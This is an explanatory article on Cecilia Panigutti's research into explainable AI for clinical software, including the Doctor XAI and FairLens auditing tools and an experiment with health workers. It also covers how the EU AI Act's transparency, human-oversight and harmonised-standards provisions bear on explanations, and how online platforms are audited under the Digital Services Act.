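# Cecilia Panigutti on explainable AI and technical standards for the EU AI Act

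## Who is Cecilia Panigutti, and what do explainability and harmonised standards mean?

Cecilia Panigutti is a data scientist who works on explainable AI (XAI), meaning techniques that present the reasons for an AI system's output in terms a person can understand. Panigutti first built such techniques for medical software in Pisa, then moved to the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, to work on the EU AI Act, the regulation on artificial intelligence that entered into force on 1 August 2024. The earlier work is relevant to the Act because the Act obliges the makers of certain AI systems to make them understandable enough for people to supervise. In 2022, Panigutti and three co-authors tested whether explanations actually help people do this, with a small group of nurses, doctors and other health workers.

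Panigutti took a doctorate in data science at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa, supervised by the computer scientist Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa and the legal scholar Giovanni Comandè of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna. In the thesis, *eXplainable AI for trustworthy healthcare applications*, Panigutti (2022) also thanks Fosca Giannotti, who co-led the XAI project, a research programme funded by the European Research Council. *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, the project's report published on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, lists two pieces of the doctoral work among the project's results: Doctor XAI, a method for explaining predictions made from medical records, and the 2022 experiment with health workers.

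Nearly all of Panigutti's publications have several authors. In the bibliography dblp's *Cecilia Panigutti*, the turn towards law shows in 2023, when two more papers on clinical explanations appeared alongside one, with ten co-authors, on the role of XAI under the AI Act. The last affiliation on record is the JRC, in February 2024, when Gomez Gutierrez, Soler Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT)*, listed Panigutti among the centre's authors. A review of ways to audit online platforms followed in June 2025, by Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025), in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*

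### Two kinds of black box

A black-box model is one whose reasoning people cannot follow, and Panigutti distinguishes two reasons for this. The first is complexity. A deep learning model may have millions of parameters, and nobody can work out from inspecting them why it gave a patient a particular diagnosis. The second is secrecy, where the owner of a commercial product withholds the source code, specifications and training data. A secret model can be simple, such as a ten-line list of rules that people could easily read if the vendor released it.

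The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer can avoid complexity by choosing a simpler model, if one performs well enough. A hospital that buys a proprietary clinical decision support system (software that gives health professionals predictions or suggestions about a patient) doesn't have that choice. Unless the vendor reveals how the product works, the hospital can only enter cases and look at the outputs.

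Some machine learning researchers reply that doctors are black boxes too, since no physician can list every factor behind a diagnosis. Panigutti answers that doctors still have an ethical duty to explain clinical decisions to patients, and can be held accountable when a diagnosis does harm. That seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't refute the researchers' factual claim, because the reasons a doctor gives may also leave out part of how they reached the diagnosis.

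### Readable models and explanations after the fact

One way to avoid an opaque model is never to build it. A transparent-by-design model is simple enough to read directly: a linear formula, a short decision tree, an ordered list of if-then rules. Panigutti illustrates the benefit with work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, who predicted pneumonia risk with a model that adds up separate contributions, each depending on one feature of the patient or on a pair of features. Schematically, with age and asthma as the features:

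risk score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(age, asthma) + …

Anyone can plot each term and see what it adds to the score. When Caruana and colleagues did so, they saw that the model rated patients with asthma as having a low risk of dying from pneumonia complications, which is medically backwards. The model made this error because its data didn't include the treatment those patients had received. If hospitals treat asthmatic patients more intensively, and more of them survive as a result, a model trained only on diagnoses and survival will learn to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. A hospital that used such scores to decide whom to send home could then deny asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their risk.

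Panigutti uses the case as a warning against black boxes in medicine, and it is a good argument for being able to inspect a model. Because their model was readable, Caruana and colleagues could see the mistake in its term for asthma. The case doesn't establish that an opaque model would have hidden the error from every possible test.

People usually defend black boxes for their accuracy. Deep learning models capture complicated relationships between variables without much manual preparation of the data, so they tend to reach higher accuracy with less effort. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, because analysts who go back and forth between the problem, the data and the model often find a representation of the data in which a simple model performs as well as an opaque one. Panigutti accepts transparency by design as the ideal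 but names two limits to it. Readable models struggle to compete when the task has many possible answers, such as predicting every diagnosis a patient will receive at the next visit. And an auditor examining somebody else's proprietary software can't replace it with a readable model, because the audit is of the software as it stands.

The remaining approach is post-hoc explanation, which extracts an explanation from a model after its training. Some post-hoc methods need access to the model's internals, such as the attention scores that certain neural networks use to weight parts of their input (several researchers dispute that these scores explain anything). Others need only inputs and outputs, so they also work on models whose internals are secret. A common technique of this kind is to train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box either overall or only for cases close to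 a given one. The local version relies on an intuition that the CORDIS report states for the XAI project's own methods, that the boundary between one prediction and another may be very complicated across all patients and still be simple close to a single patient.

A surrogate imitates the black box, so its explanation is only as good as its fidelity, meaning how often it gives the same output as the black box. A readable model avoids this problem because the rules people read are the ones that produced the prediction. A local surrogate's explanation also applies to only one prediction and may be wrong about the next patient.

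Panigutti also objects that most XAI methods ignore the field of application. One survey found that machine learning engineers mainly use explanations to debug their own models, but clinicians want something different from them. In her thesis, she therefore pursues methods that build medical knowledge into the explanation, then tests the results with clinicians.

### The three tasks in the thesis

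Panigutti's thesis begins with ethics and law, which set the aims of its technical chapters. Panigutti compares American, Chinese and European approaches to AI in healthcare and judges the European framework the most complete. Its core is a set of seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which an expert group appointed by the Commission published in 2019. The requirements range from privacy to environmental wellbeing, and Panigutti identifies three places where XAI can contribute.

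- **Transparency.** Here the task is technical: to explain a particular output of a model too complex to read. Doctor XAI belongs to this part.
- **Auditability.** An outsider should be able to assess a system, including a proprietary one, and find out whether it fails some groups of patients more than others. Panigutti and colleagues built a tool called FairLens for this.
- **Human oversight.** The health professional should be able to tell when the system is wrong and step in. The experiment with health workers addresses this task.

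An explanation must do something different for each task. For transparency, Panigutti measures an explanation's fidelity and length, which can both be computed without asking anyone. Those measures are not enough for oversight, because a faithful, short explanation might still leave a nurse confused or too trusting. Panigutti treats all three requirements as necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy AI, and concludes that explainability in healthcare is more than a technical issue.

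The thesis links oversight to Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act. In April 2022 the Act was still a proposal, which the Commission had put forward a year earlier. The text that now binds companies was adopted later.

### What the AI Act asks for

The Act bans a few practices and places its strictest remaining requirements on high-risk AI systems. Broadly, a system is high-risk if Annex III lists its use, such as remote biometric identification, or if it belongs to certain products that EU safety law already regulates, which Annex I covers. Software that counts as a medical device can qualify by the second route, so the Act can cover clinical decision support. A Joint Research Centre brief on the Act's standards lists requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, logging, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

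The duties fall on the provider and the deployer, both defined on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. If a company sells a diagnostic tool to a hospital, the company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the patient is neither. According to the same page, the transparency duties start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products.

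The European Commission's *Article 13*, a text of the law that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, centres on the requirement that a high-risk system be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to understand what its output means and put that output to proper use. The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover, among other things, the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances that may reduce it, known or foreseeable risks, the oversight measures and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups of people.

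Explanation comes up once, in that list. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. On its face, this is a duty to tell the deployer about such capabilities where they exist, which is weaker than a duty to build them. Under Article 13, the hospital receives this information as the deployer, but the patient receives nothing directly.

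Article 14 concerns human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the effort must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the people who do the overseeing must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

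- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

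XAI is most directly relevant to interpreting the output, but it could either reduce or increase automation bias. An explanation might expose a bad recommendation or make it more persuasive.

### How a standard acquires legal force

None of these clauses includes a test for compliance. A provider who reads "sufficiently transparent" learns what result the law requires but very little about how to show that a product achieves it. The EU addresses this with harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support a law.

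For the AI Act, the European Commission has asked two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including human oversight and transparency. JTC 21, a joint committee the two bodies set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts join through their national standards organisations. The Commission says its officials attend the meetings as observers and advisers but do not write the text.

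In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) describe how the drafters work. The drafters use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. An annex maps each requirement to the legal provision it supports, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping. The national bodies comment and vote.

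A standard has no special legal effect when CEN and CENELEC publish it. The Commission first checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette. A system that follows the cited standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities must assume it meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can show otherwise. *Article 40*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits this presumption to the requirements that the standard covers. For example, if the maker of a diagnostic tool followed a cited standard on logging, it could rely on the presumption for the tool's logs but would still have to prove by other means that a nurse can oversee the tool.

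Bisconti and Galisai point out that the obligation to comply with the law remains, but the burden of evidence shifts. They argue that without standards, each provider would have to invent its own proof, and assessors would face evidence with little in common from case to case. For human oversight, they suggest that a standard could require an interface where operators can inspect the key variables behind a decision, override the output and record what they decided. An assessor could check for each of these features. They are less hopeful about using explanations to prove safety. In their view, nobody can yet explain the internal mechanism of many AI systems in a way that engineers would accept as proof, so the evidence has to come from tests, statistics and structured argument.

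### The JRC's place in this

The JRC supplies the Commission with research and technical advice. It includes the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), which Panigutti and colleagues presented in the February 2024 report. According to the centre's *About ECAT*, it opened in April 2023 to help enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and its staff inspect platforms' algorithms and do research. Panigutti has also co-written JRC research on the standards planned for the AI Act.

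A JRC report can influence what the Commission does, and is partly meant to. The Joint Research Centre (2025) expected the findings in its collection of studies on general-purpose AI to inform policy and regulatory work under the Act. But the analysis belongs to the named authors, and the Commission sets policy through formal steps, such as proposing a law, requesting a standard or citing one in the Official Journal. If JRC researchers conclude that a draft standard leaves a gap, the Commission may act on the finding or ignore it, and a provider's legal duties stay the same until a formal act changes them.

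## How can an opaque system be explained and audited from outside?

When a vendor keeps its software secret, a hospital can examine only the outputs. Panigutti's doctoral research produced two main tools for analyzing them. Doctor XAI explains a single prediction about a patient. FairLens looks for groups of patients for whom a system works badly, then uses Doctor XAI to explain the errors.

### How Doctor XAI builds an explanation

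*Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) explains the predictions of Doctor AI, a neural network that reads a patient's past hospital visits and predicts the diagnoses at the next one. The network receives each visit as a list of ICD-9 codes, which hospitals assign at the end of a stay and use for billing. The codes form a tree that runs from general to specific conditions. For example, 276 covers disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance, and 276.4, one level below it, is a mixed acid-base disorder. Computer scientists call such a structured set of concepts an ontology.

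Doctor XAI trains a small decision tree, the surrogate, to imitate the black box for patients similar to the one in question:

1. Find the *k* real patients whose histories are most similar to this patient's.
2. Make altered copies of those patients by deleting some of their diagnoses.
3. Give the altered histories to the black box and record what it predicts.
4. Train a decision tree on the altered histories and the recorded predictions.
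5. Follow the original patient's path through the tree and write its conditions down as a rule.

The first step needs a measure of similarity. If a program only checks whether two codes are identical, a broken wrist is as far from a broken hand as from food poisoning. Panigutti and colleagues instead use the Wu-Palmer score, which depends on where two codes sit in the ontology:

WuP(c₁, c₂) = 2·d(L, R) / [d(c₁, L) + d(c₂, L) + 2·d(L, R)]

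Here L is the most specific category that contains both codes, R is the root of the ontology, and d is the number of steps between two points. Suppose category 276 is three steps below the root. Codes 276.1 and 276.4 are each one step below 276, so their similarity is 6 / (1 + 1 + 6) = 0.75. Two codes that share only the root score 0, and a code compared with itself scores 1.

The similarity between codes is then used to calculate the distance between two visits, which is the smallest total weight of the edits needed to turn one list of codes into the other. Adding or deleting a code has a weight of 1, and replacing one code with another has a weight of 1 minus their similarity. The distance between a visit that contains only 276.1 and one that contains only 276.4 is therefore 0.25. If the second visit also contains an unrelated code, the distance rises to 1.25.

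Patients have different numbers of visits, so whole histories are compared using dynamic time warping. This algorithm aligns two sequences and can stretch either one, for instance by matching one visit to two consecutive visits in the other history. It then adds up the distances between matched visits in the best alignment. Two patients whose illnesses took a similar course at different speeds can therefore still count as close.

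### Deleting related diagnoses together

The ontology also guides how the method alters the neighbours. In the thesis, Panigutti gives the example of a patient with four visits:

[276.1, 276.2], [276.4, 530.1], [507, 530], [276.2, 530.19]

The history contains seven different codes. If a program could keep or delete each one separately, there would be 2⁷ = 128 possible versions, and most of them wouldn't isolate a distinct condition. Deleting 276.1 but leaving 276.2, for instance, says little about whether fluid and electrolyte disorders matter to the prediction. Doctor XAI groups the codes by their general condition (276, 507 and 530), which leaves 2³ = 8 versions. If it happens to pick 276.4, it deletes every code that begins with 276, and the patient becomes:

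[ ], [530.1], [507, 530], [530.19]

MARLENA, an earlier method that Panigutti developed with three colleagues for data in ordinary tables, altered each feature independently, which could produce unrealistic patients.

Doctor XAI alters the neighbours of the patient whose prediction needs explaining, rather than the patient, because the black box might give every altered copy of a single patient the same prediction. A decision tree can't learn a boundary from examples that all have the same label.

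Decision trees also can't take sequences of visits as input. Doctor XAI therefore turns each code into a number that records when it occurred. It adds 0.5 if the code appears in the last visit, 0.25 if it appears in the one before, 0.125 for the one before that, and so on. In the example above, code 276.2 occurs in the first and last of four visits, so its value is 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625. Because the numbers keep the timing, a person can translate the tree's conditions back into clinical terms. In one explanation, the condition on code 584.5 had a threshold of about 0.125, which means the diagnosis had to appear at least once in the last three visits.

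### How well the rules imitate the model

Panigutti and colleagues trained Doctor AI on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. They kept the 7,499 patients with at least two visits and, for 1,000 randomly chosen from these, explained the ten diagnosis groups the model rated most likely. They compared the full method with two versions that used less of the ontology. Both versions altered the neighbours by drawing each feature's value from a normal distribution, as though diagnoses were unrelated.

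The main measure was fidelity, which they calculated on altered patients that the decision tree had not seen in training. It is an F1 score, so it falls both when the tree predicts diagnoses that the black box doesn't and when it misses diagnoses that the black box does predict. The averages were:

| Use of the ontology | 10 neighbours | 30 neighbours | 50 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| To choose and alter neighbours | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
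| To choose neighbours only | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| None | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

With 10 neighbours, the full method did clearly better than the version without the ontology (0.89 against 0.77), but with 50 the gap almost disappeared. Panigutti says the ontology helped at both stages, but most of the benefit seems to come from deleting related codes together. Using the ontology only to choose neighbours did slightly worse than not using it at all, except with 30 neighbours.

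The thesis also concludes that training on altered patients always raised fidelity. This is true of the full method but not, on average, of the other two versions. With 30 neighbours and no ontology, decision trees trained on the real patients alone reached 0.69, well above the 0.47 in the table. Comparing the rows is also complicated because each version's fidelity appears to have been measured on the altered patients it generated, and some sets of patients may be easier to imitate than others.

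For the patient whose prediction was being explained, the surrogate's agreement with the black box (the "hit" score) was at least 0.98 for all three versions with 10 neighbours. High scores are easy to get on this measure because the black box predicts only ten of the 272 possible diagnosis groups. A tree that predicted none would agree on the other 262 and score about 0.96. Rules grew longer as the number of neighbours increased, because the tree had to approximate the black box over a wider range of patients. With many neighbours, the full method's rules also varied more in length than those of the version that used the ontology only to choose neighbours.

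Doctor AI itself wasn't very accurate on these data. Its top ten predictions included 35.0% of the diagnosis groups that patients later received, compared with 38.3% for a simple rule that predicted each patient's most frequent past diagnoses, though Doctor AI did better than the rule with 20 or 30 predictions. Panigutti and colleagues say that accuracy was not their goal. That is fair, since the surrogate only has to match the model, but a doctor could still receive a faithful explanation of a poor prediction.

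### Why a surrogate can mislead

Even at a fidelity of 0.89, the tree and the black box sometimes disagree, and readers cannot tell from the rule alone when its conditions are not the ones that matter to the model. Panigutti discusses two general criticisms of surrogate explanations.

One limitation is that running the method twice on the same patient can produce two different explanations, because the altered patients are partly random. Panigutti suggests generating several sets of altered patients and merging the results, though this would take much longer, and the thesis doesn't include a test of how stable Doctor XAI's explanations are. That seems a serious gap for a clinical tool, because a nurse who gets two different reasons for the same prediction about the same patient has little basis for trusting either.

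The other criticism, part of Cynthia Rudin's case for readable models, is that a post-hoc explanation makes the user depend on two models instead of one. Panigutti calls this valid but still wants surrogates for auditing proprietary software, and says developers can also use them for debugging. But the thesis describes XAI as in its infancy, with critical problems to solve before anyone deploys it.

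### FairLens: finding the patients a system fails

Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues (2021) designed the auditing tool FairLens for someone like the head of a hospital's IT department, who is deciding whether to adopt a product and can test it on the hospital's own records.

FairLens first groups the records by age, ethnicity, gender and type of health insurance, which serves as a rough indicator of wealth. It also considers combinations, such as women over 65 on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. It groups visits rather than people because a person's age and insurance can change. It leaves out first visits because the model has no history from which to predict them.

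For each group, FairLens then compares how often the model predicts each diagnosis with how often doctors recorded it. The disparity score is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much one distribution would have to change to become the other. A high score means that the mix of diagnoses the model predicts for the group differs greatly from the mix doctors recorded.

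Small groups can get high scores by chance. An earlier preprint by Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues (2020), also called *FairLens*, ranked groups without correcting for this, and its top group had a size of only 16. For the journal version, they drew 1,000 random samples of each group size, ignoring demographics, and flagged a group only if its score exceeded the 95th percentile of those samples. This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the audit covered 340 overlapping groups and about 17 would exceed that threshold by chance even if demographics made no difference.

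Once the auditor has chosen a group, FairLens lists the three diagnoses that the model over-predicts most and the three it under-predicts most. The auditor picks one, Doctor XAI produces a rule for each case in which the model got that diagnosis wrong, and another algorithm, GlocalX, merges the rules into a shorter set. Because the list is based on comparing frequencies, it can miss errors that cancel out, such as when the model misses a condition in one patient and wrongly predicts it in another.

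### The missed heart valve disorders

Panigutti and colleagues tested the tool on Doctor AI, which they trained on part of MIMIC-IV, a newer release of the Boston data, and treated as a fictional commercial product. The records of 8,739 other patients stood in for the hospital's own archive. The groups with the highest disparity scores were mostly older patients. One was Asian patients over 65, who had 286 visits and a score above the chance threshold.

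In that group the model under-predicted hepatitis most, then a category of joint disorders, then heart valve disorders. Panigutti and colleagues examined the valve disorders because they can be severe and may need surgery. These disorders' share of the predicted diagnoses was only 0.7 percentage points below their share of the recorded ones. FairLens found 19 patients whose valve disorder the model had missed, and GlocalX reduced the 19 rules for these patients to five.

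The final report attributes 13 of the 19 errors to the absence of a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, at the last visit. This is a useful clue because it suggests that the model relies on recent atrial fibrillation as a sign of valve disease and misses patients who don't have it. The explanation for five more cases is a list of eleven conditions, including a rare lymphoma, a history of colon polyps and a do-not-resuscitate order. It is hard to see how a doctor could use this list. Since FairLens counts visits, the five cases might even be five visits by the same person.

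The rules describe histories that are associated with the error but don't show what caused it. They also come only from the group under investigation. If the model misses valve disorders just as often in white patients without atrial fibrillation, the rule explains the error but not the disparity between groups.

### A test with a known bias

In a real audit, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so Panigutti and colleagues also built a test case with a known answer. They removed 90% of the patients with "Other" insurance from the training data and trained Doctor AI on the rest. For comparison, they trained a second copy on a random sample of the same size, so that the amount of data could not explain any difference between the two.

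Standard accuracy scores differed little between the biased model and the comparison model. In their top 30 predictions, the biased model captured 67.1% of diagnosis groups overall and the comparison model 68.3%. Even among patients with "Other" insurance, the standard scores stayed level or dipped slightly, but the disparity score rose clearly. When FairLens ranked all the groups from most to least disparity, the average position of groups with "Other" insurance moved from 111 to 94, making it the worst-served insurance type, ahead of Medicare.

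This is good evidence that the score can detect a bias that the usual measures miss. But the bias was crude. Removing those patients also removed almost all children under 15 from the training data, and groups of children had some of the highest scores. The experiment doesn't show how small a bias FairLens could find.

### What the auditor still has to decide

FairLens assumes the recorded diagnoses are correct, but they may not be. Coders make mistakes when they translate doctors' notes into ICD-9 codes, and hospitals sometimes choose codes that pay better. Several studies suggest that coding varies with the patient's insurance, which is one of the attributes FairLens uses to group patients. A disparity could therefore come from the model, from how the hospital treated its patients, or from how it billed for them. Panigutti and colleagues acknowledge that FairLens can't identify the source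 of a bias.

FairLens cannot determine whether a disparity is unfair. The team deliberately left that to the auditor, who has to decide whether a difference between groups has a medical justification. This seems right, but it makes it crucial that the auditor understands the output, and in 2021 the team had not yet tested FairLens with hospital experts. They later tested Doctor XAI's explanations on health workers, some of whom found them hard to use.

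### Auditing platforms under the Digital Services Act

At the JRC, Panigutti returned to outside audits in the context of the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including those from their algorithms. Panigutti led the 2025 review of how people investigate such risks. The team began with about 300 studies, selected 40 to read in full and added others from their references. They sorted the studies by purpose into four types.

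- Risk-uncovering studies bring an unknown problem to light, often because users notice something odd. Users of Booking.com, for example, noticed that the site inflated low review scores, and tested this by submitting different ratings.
- Reverse-engineering studies work out what drives an algorithm. Researchers ran pairs of matched TikTok accounts that differed in one behaviour and found that following other accounts had the strongest effect on recommendations.
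- Interface design studies ask how a platform's layout shapes what people do. One argued that YouTube's comment section rewards provocation, because the comments with the most engagement appear at the top and downvotes don't cancel upvotes.
- Risk-measuring studies estimate how much an algorithm contributes to a particular harm. In one, automated accounts with different viewing histories watched YouTube videos so that researchers could count how many misleading videos the site then recommended.

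The types can build on one another. A journalist's discovery can prompt an experiment on how the algorithm works, which then helps researchers measure the harm properly. FairLens combines measurement with some reverse engineering. Its auditor can query the model at will and check its answers against the hospital's records, but a researcher studying TikTok normally has neither that access nor comparable records.

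Platform researchers have to collect data in other ways, and each has drawbacks. Platforms decide what their official data interfaces release, and several have recently restricted them. Programs that copy public web pages may breach the terms of service and stop working when a page changes. People who donate their own data may not be typical users. Fake accounts give researchers more control but don't behave quite like real people.

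The Digital Services Act should help outside auditors by requiring large platforms to publish a repository of the advertisements they show, and online platforms to submit their reasons for moderation decisions to a public database. Article 40 also lets approved researchers request data that isn't public. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes this procedure as complex and notes that a request must help researchers understand systemic risks in the EU or judge whether platforms have reduced them enough.

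The auditors who carry out the yearly compliance checks under the Act are in a better position, because platforms must give them meaningful access to internal systems, including test environments. But most published methods assume an outside auditor, so they offer little guidance on how to use that access. Outside researchers still see very little of the tests that platforms run on themselves. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *Auditing the Algorithms* (2025), a summary of the review, lists this as a remaining gap. Panigutti and colleagues hope that the risk assessments platforms must now publish will narrow it.

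## Do explanations improve human oversight, and does the AI Act require them?

In 2022, Panigutti, Andrea Beretta, Fosca Giannotti and Dino Pedreschi tested Doctor XAI's explanations on health workers. They recruited 31 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and dropped three from the analysis. The remaining 28 were 20 nurses, five doctors, a healthcare assistant, a dietetic assistant and an ambulance call dispatcher.

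Each participant read a patient's history and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100%, the chance that the patient would soon have a heart attack. They then saw Doctor AI's prediction and made a second estimate. Everyone did this for two similar patients, once with only the prediction and once with Doctor XAI's explanation as well. The explanation showed in blue the diagnoses that mattered to the prediction and in yellow any absent diagnoses that would have changed it, and summarised both in writing.

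### How far the health workers moved

The main measure was the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves after seeing it:

WOA = |F − I| / |A − I|

Here, I is the initial estimate, F is the final estimate, and A is the advice. Suppose a nurse starts at 40%, the advice is 100%, and the nurse ends at 58%. The nurse has moved 18 of a possible 60 points, so the weight is 0.3.

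The median weight was 0 with the prediction alone, meaning at least half of the participants ignored it. Adding the explanation raised the median to 0.31 (p = 0.002). The explanation had no statistically significant effect on participants' confidence in the estimate (p = 0.87), their stated trust in the system (p = 0.88) or their intention to use it (p = 0.08). With only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, particularly on intention to use.

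In written comments, 54% of participants asked for an explanation after seeing the bare prediction, but most were dissatisfied with the one they got. One doctor had expected the explanation to make the decision easier, but said it made deciding a "lengthy and arduous process", with too much on the screen. The share who reported no difficulties fell from 85% to 68%. One nurse thought the tool could help nurses justify keeping a patient in hospital when the doctors wanted to discharge them. Many participants also worried about AI replacing them, whichever version they had just used.

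### Following advice and judging it

Panigutti and colleagues interpreted the higher weight of advice as a sign of implicit trust. They could not test whether people placed that trust well, because they had chosen only patients whose heart attack the system predicted correctly, so any move towards its advice improved the estimate.

Oversight requires people to follow good advice and reject bad advice. An explanation that raised the weight of advice by 0.31 whether or not the system was right would help some patients and harm others, and the nurse would be no better at telling good advice from bad. The experiment can't distinguish that kind of explanation from one that persuades people only when the system is right.

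Panigutti suspects automation bias because participants relied more on the system even though they thought poorly of its explanation. The suspicion is reasonable, and the thesis cites earlier studies in which explanations increased overreliance on clinical software. But the closing chapter lists a tendency of explanations to increase automation bias among the experiment's findings. The experiment can't establish this because participants were never given wrong advice.

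The measure is also rough. The system gave a yes-or-no prediction, and the researchers counted "yes" as 100%. A nurse who took "yes" to mean a 70% chance and moved from 40% to 70% would have fully accepted the advice but scored only 0.5. The formula also doesn't account for direction, so someone who moved away from the advice, from 60% to 50%, would score 0.25. Neither problem obviously favours one version of the screen, but both make a weight of 0.31 harder to interpret.

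Panigutti planned follow-up experiments with wrong suggestions and with specialists in the condition. Specialists may well react differently, because when participants saw the prediction without an explanation, those less familiar with estimating heart attack risk changed their estimates more. In the thesis, Panigutti also proposes co-design, in which clinicians help design the explanation screen from the start.

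### The argument that the Act requires no particular technique

A legal duty to provide explanations could backfire if explanations can persuade people without improving their judgement. In 2023, Panigutti and ten co-authors examined in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* whether the proposed Act contained such a duty. They were responding to a debate over whether companies would have to replace black-box models with transparent ones or whether XAI techniques might help them comply.

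*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) makes the clearest case for replacement. In an adversarial context, the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests, as a bank and an applicant it has turned down do. Bordt and colleagues found that post-hoc explanations of standard algorithms are highly ambiguous even on simple datasets. A complicated model has no single true reason against which to check an explanation, and the applicant has little basis for contesting the one the bank offers. They concluded that if the final Act required a strong form of explainability for high-risk systems, companies couldn't use black boxes.

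*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), by contrast, interprets Article 13 of the proposal as an explainability obligation whose purpose is compliance. On this reading, users must understand a system well enough to decide when to disregard or stop it, and providers and authorities must be able to check that it complies with the law.

Panigutti and colleagues concluded that the proposed Act neither required XAI nor banned black-box systems. They noted that XAI is still being intensively researched and has technical limitations. They read the Act as relying on transparency, including documentation, and human oversight to achieve its aims. This is compatible with most of what Bordt and colleagues say, because their conclusion about black boxes is conditional. If the Act doesn't require a strong form of explainability, the weakness of post-hoc methods doesn't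 make black boxes illegal.

The 2023 paper illustrates its conclusions with AI-based proctoring, software that monitors students for signs of cheating during exams. Such software is high-risk because Annex III lists this use. If Panigutti and colleagues are right, its maker would have to document how accurate it is and when it tends to fail, and design it so that staff can check and dismiss an alert. The maker wouldn't have to add an algorithm that explains each alert.

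*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024), which Panigutti co-wrote, also uses proctoring as its worked example. An AI Card is a short summary of a system's technical specification, context of use and risks, with one version for people and another for software. Golpayegani and colleagues see a difficulty with relying on documentation, because the provider has to write it before the system goes on the market, but some risks depend on the setting and may not appear until somebody uses the system there.

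### Can people interpret an output without an explanation of it?

Some researchers accept that the Act never names XAI but think it requires XAI in practice. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, say that new rules, especially in the EU, oblige companies to disclose how a model reaches its results and so implicitly require XAI. The obvious basis for this view is the Act's requirement that deployers be able to interpret a system's output.

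But people can interpret an output without knowing the model's reasons for it. Suppose a nurse reads in a tool's instructions that 60 of every 100 patients it flags go on to have a heart attack. The nurse can then correctly interpret a flag as a 60% risk. The nurse still doesn't know whether this patient is one of the 60, but can order a blood test and override the flag if the result is evidence against it. Similarly, an invigilator can check a flag from proctoring software by watching the recording of the student.

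The case for XAI is stronger when the overseer has no other way to judge the system's output. A bank employee who sees a credit score calculated from hundreds of variables can't easily check it against independent evidence. Without knowing what lowered the score, overriding it is close to guessing. Whether Articles 13 and 14 require XAI in practice therefore seems to depend on how the system is used.

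Part of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. Sovrano and colleagues describe a gap between XAI research, which often treats an explanation as a technical account of an algorithm, and the law, which treats it as a means to accountability, human control and respect for rights. If a company published a short linear formula without any test results, the model would be transparent to a computer scientist but fall well short of Article 13. The company could meet much of Article 13 by thoroughly documenting a neural network, even if nobody understood the network's internals.

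Sovrano and colleagues define an explanation broadly, as an answer to a question that helps its audience understand something. The instructions for use that the Act clearly requires count as explanations under that definition. The paper's position is therefore closer to Panigutti's than its talk of an implicit XAI requirement suggests.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further, arguing that the Act's rules on transparency and oversight implicitly require contestability, which post-hoc methods can't provide because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind an output. The point about reasoning is fair, since a surrogate imitates only the black box's answers. The legal point is weaker, because Articles 13 and 14 are about what deployers and overseers can do, and a deployer can override a system without refuting its reasoning. Contesting a decision matters more to the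 person affected by it, who now has a separate right.

### The right to explanation in Article 86

The adopted Act contains a right to explanation that the proposal lacked. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it successfully campaigned for this right. It argued that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision about credit, insurance or housing if they don't know the reasons for it.

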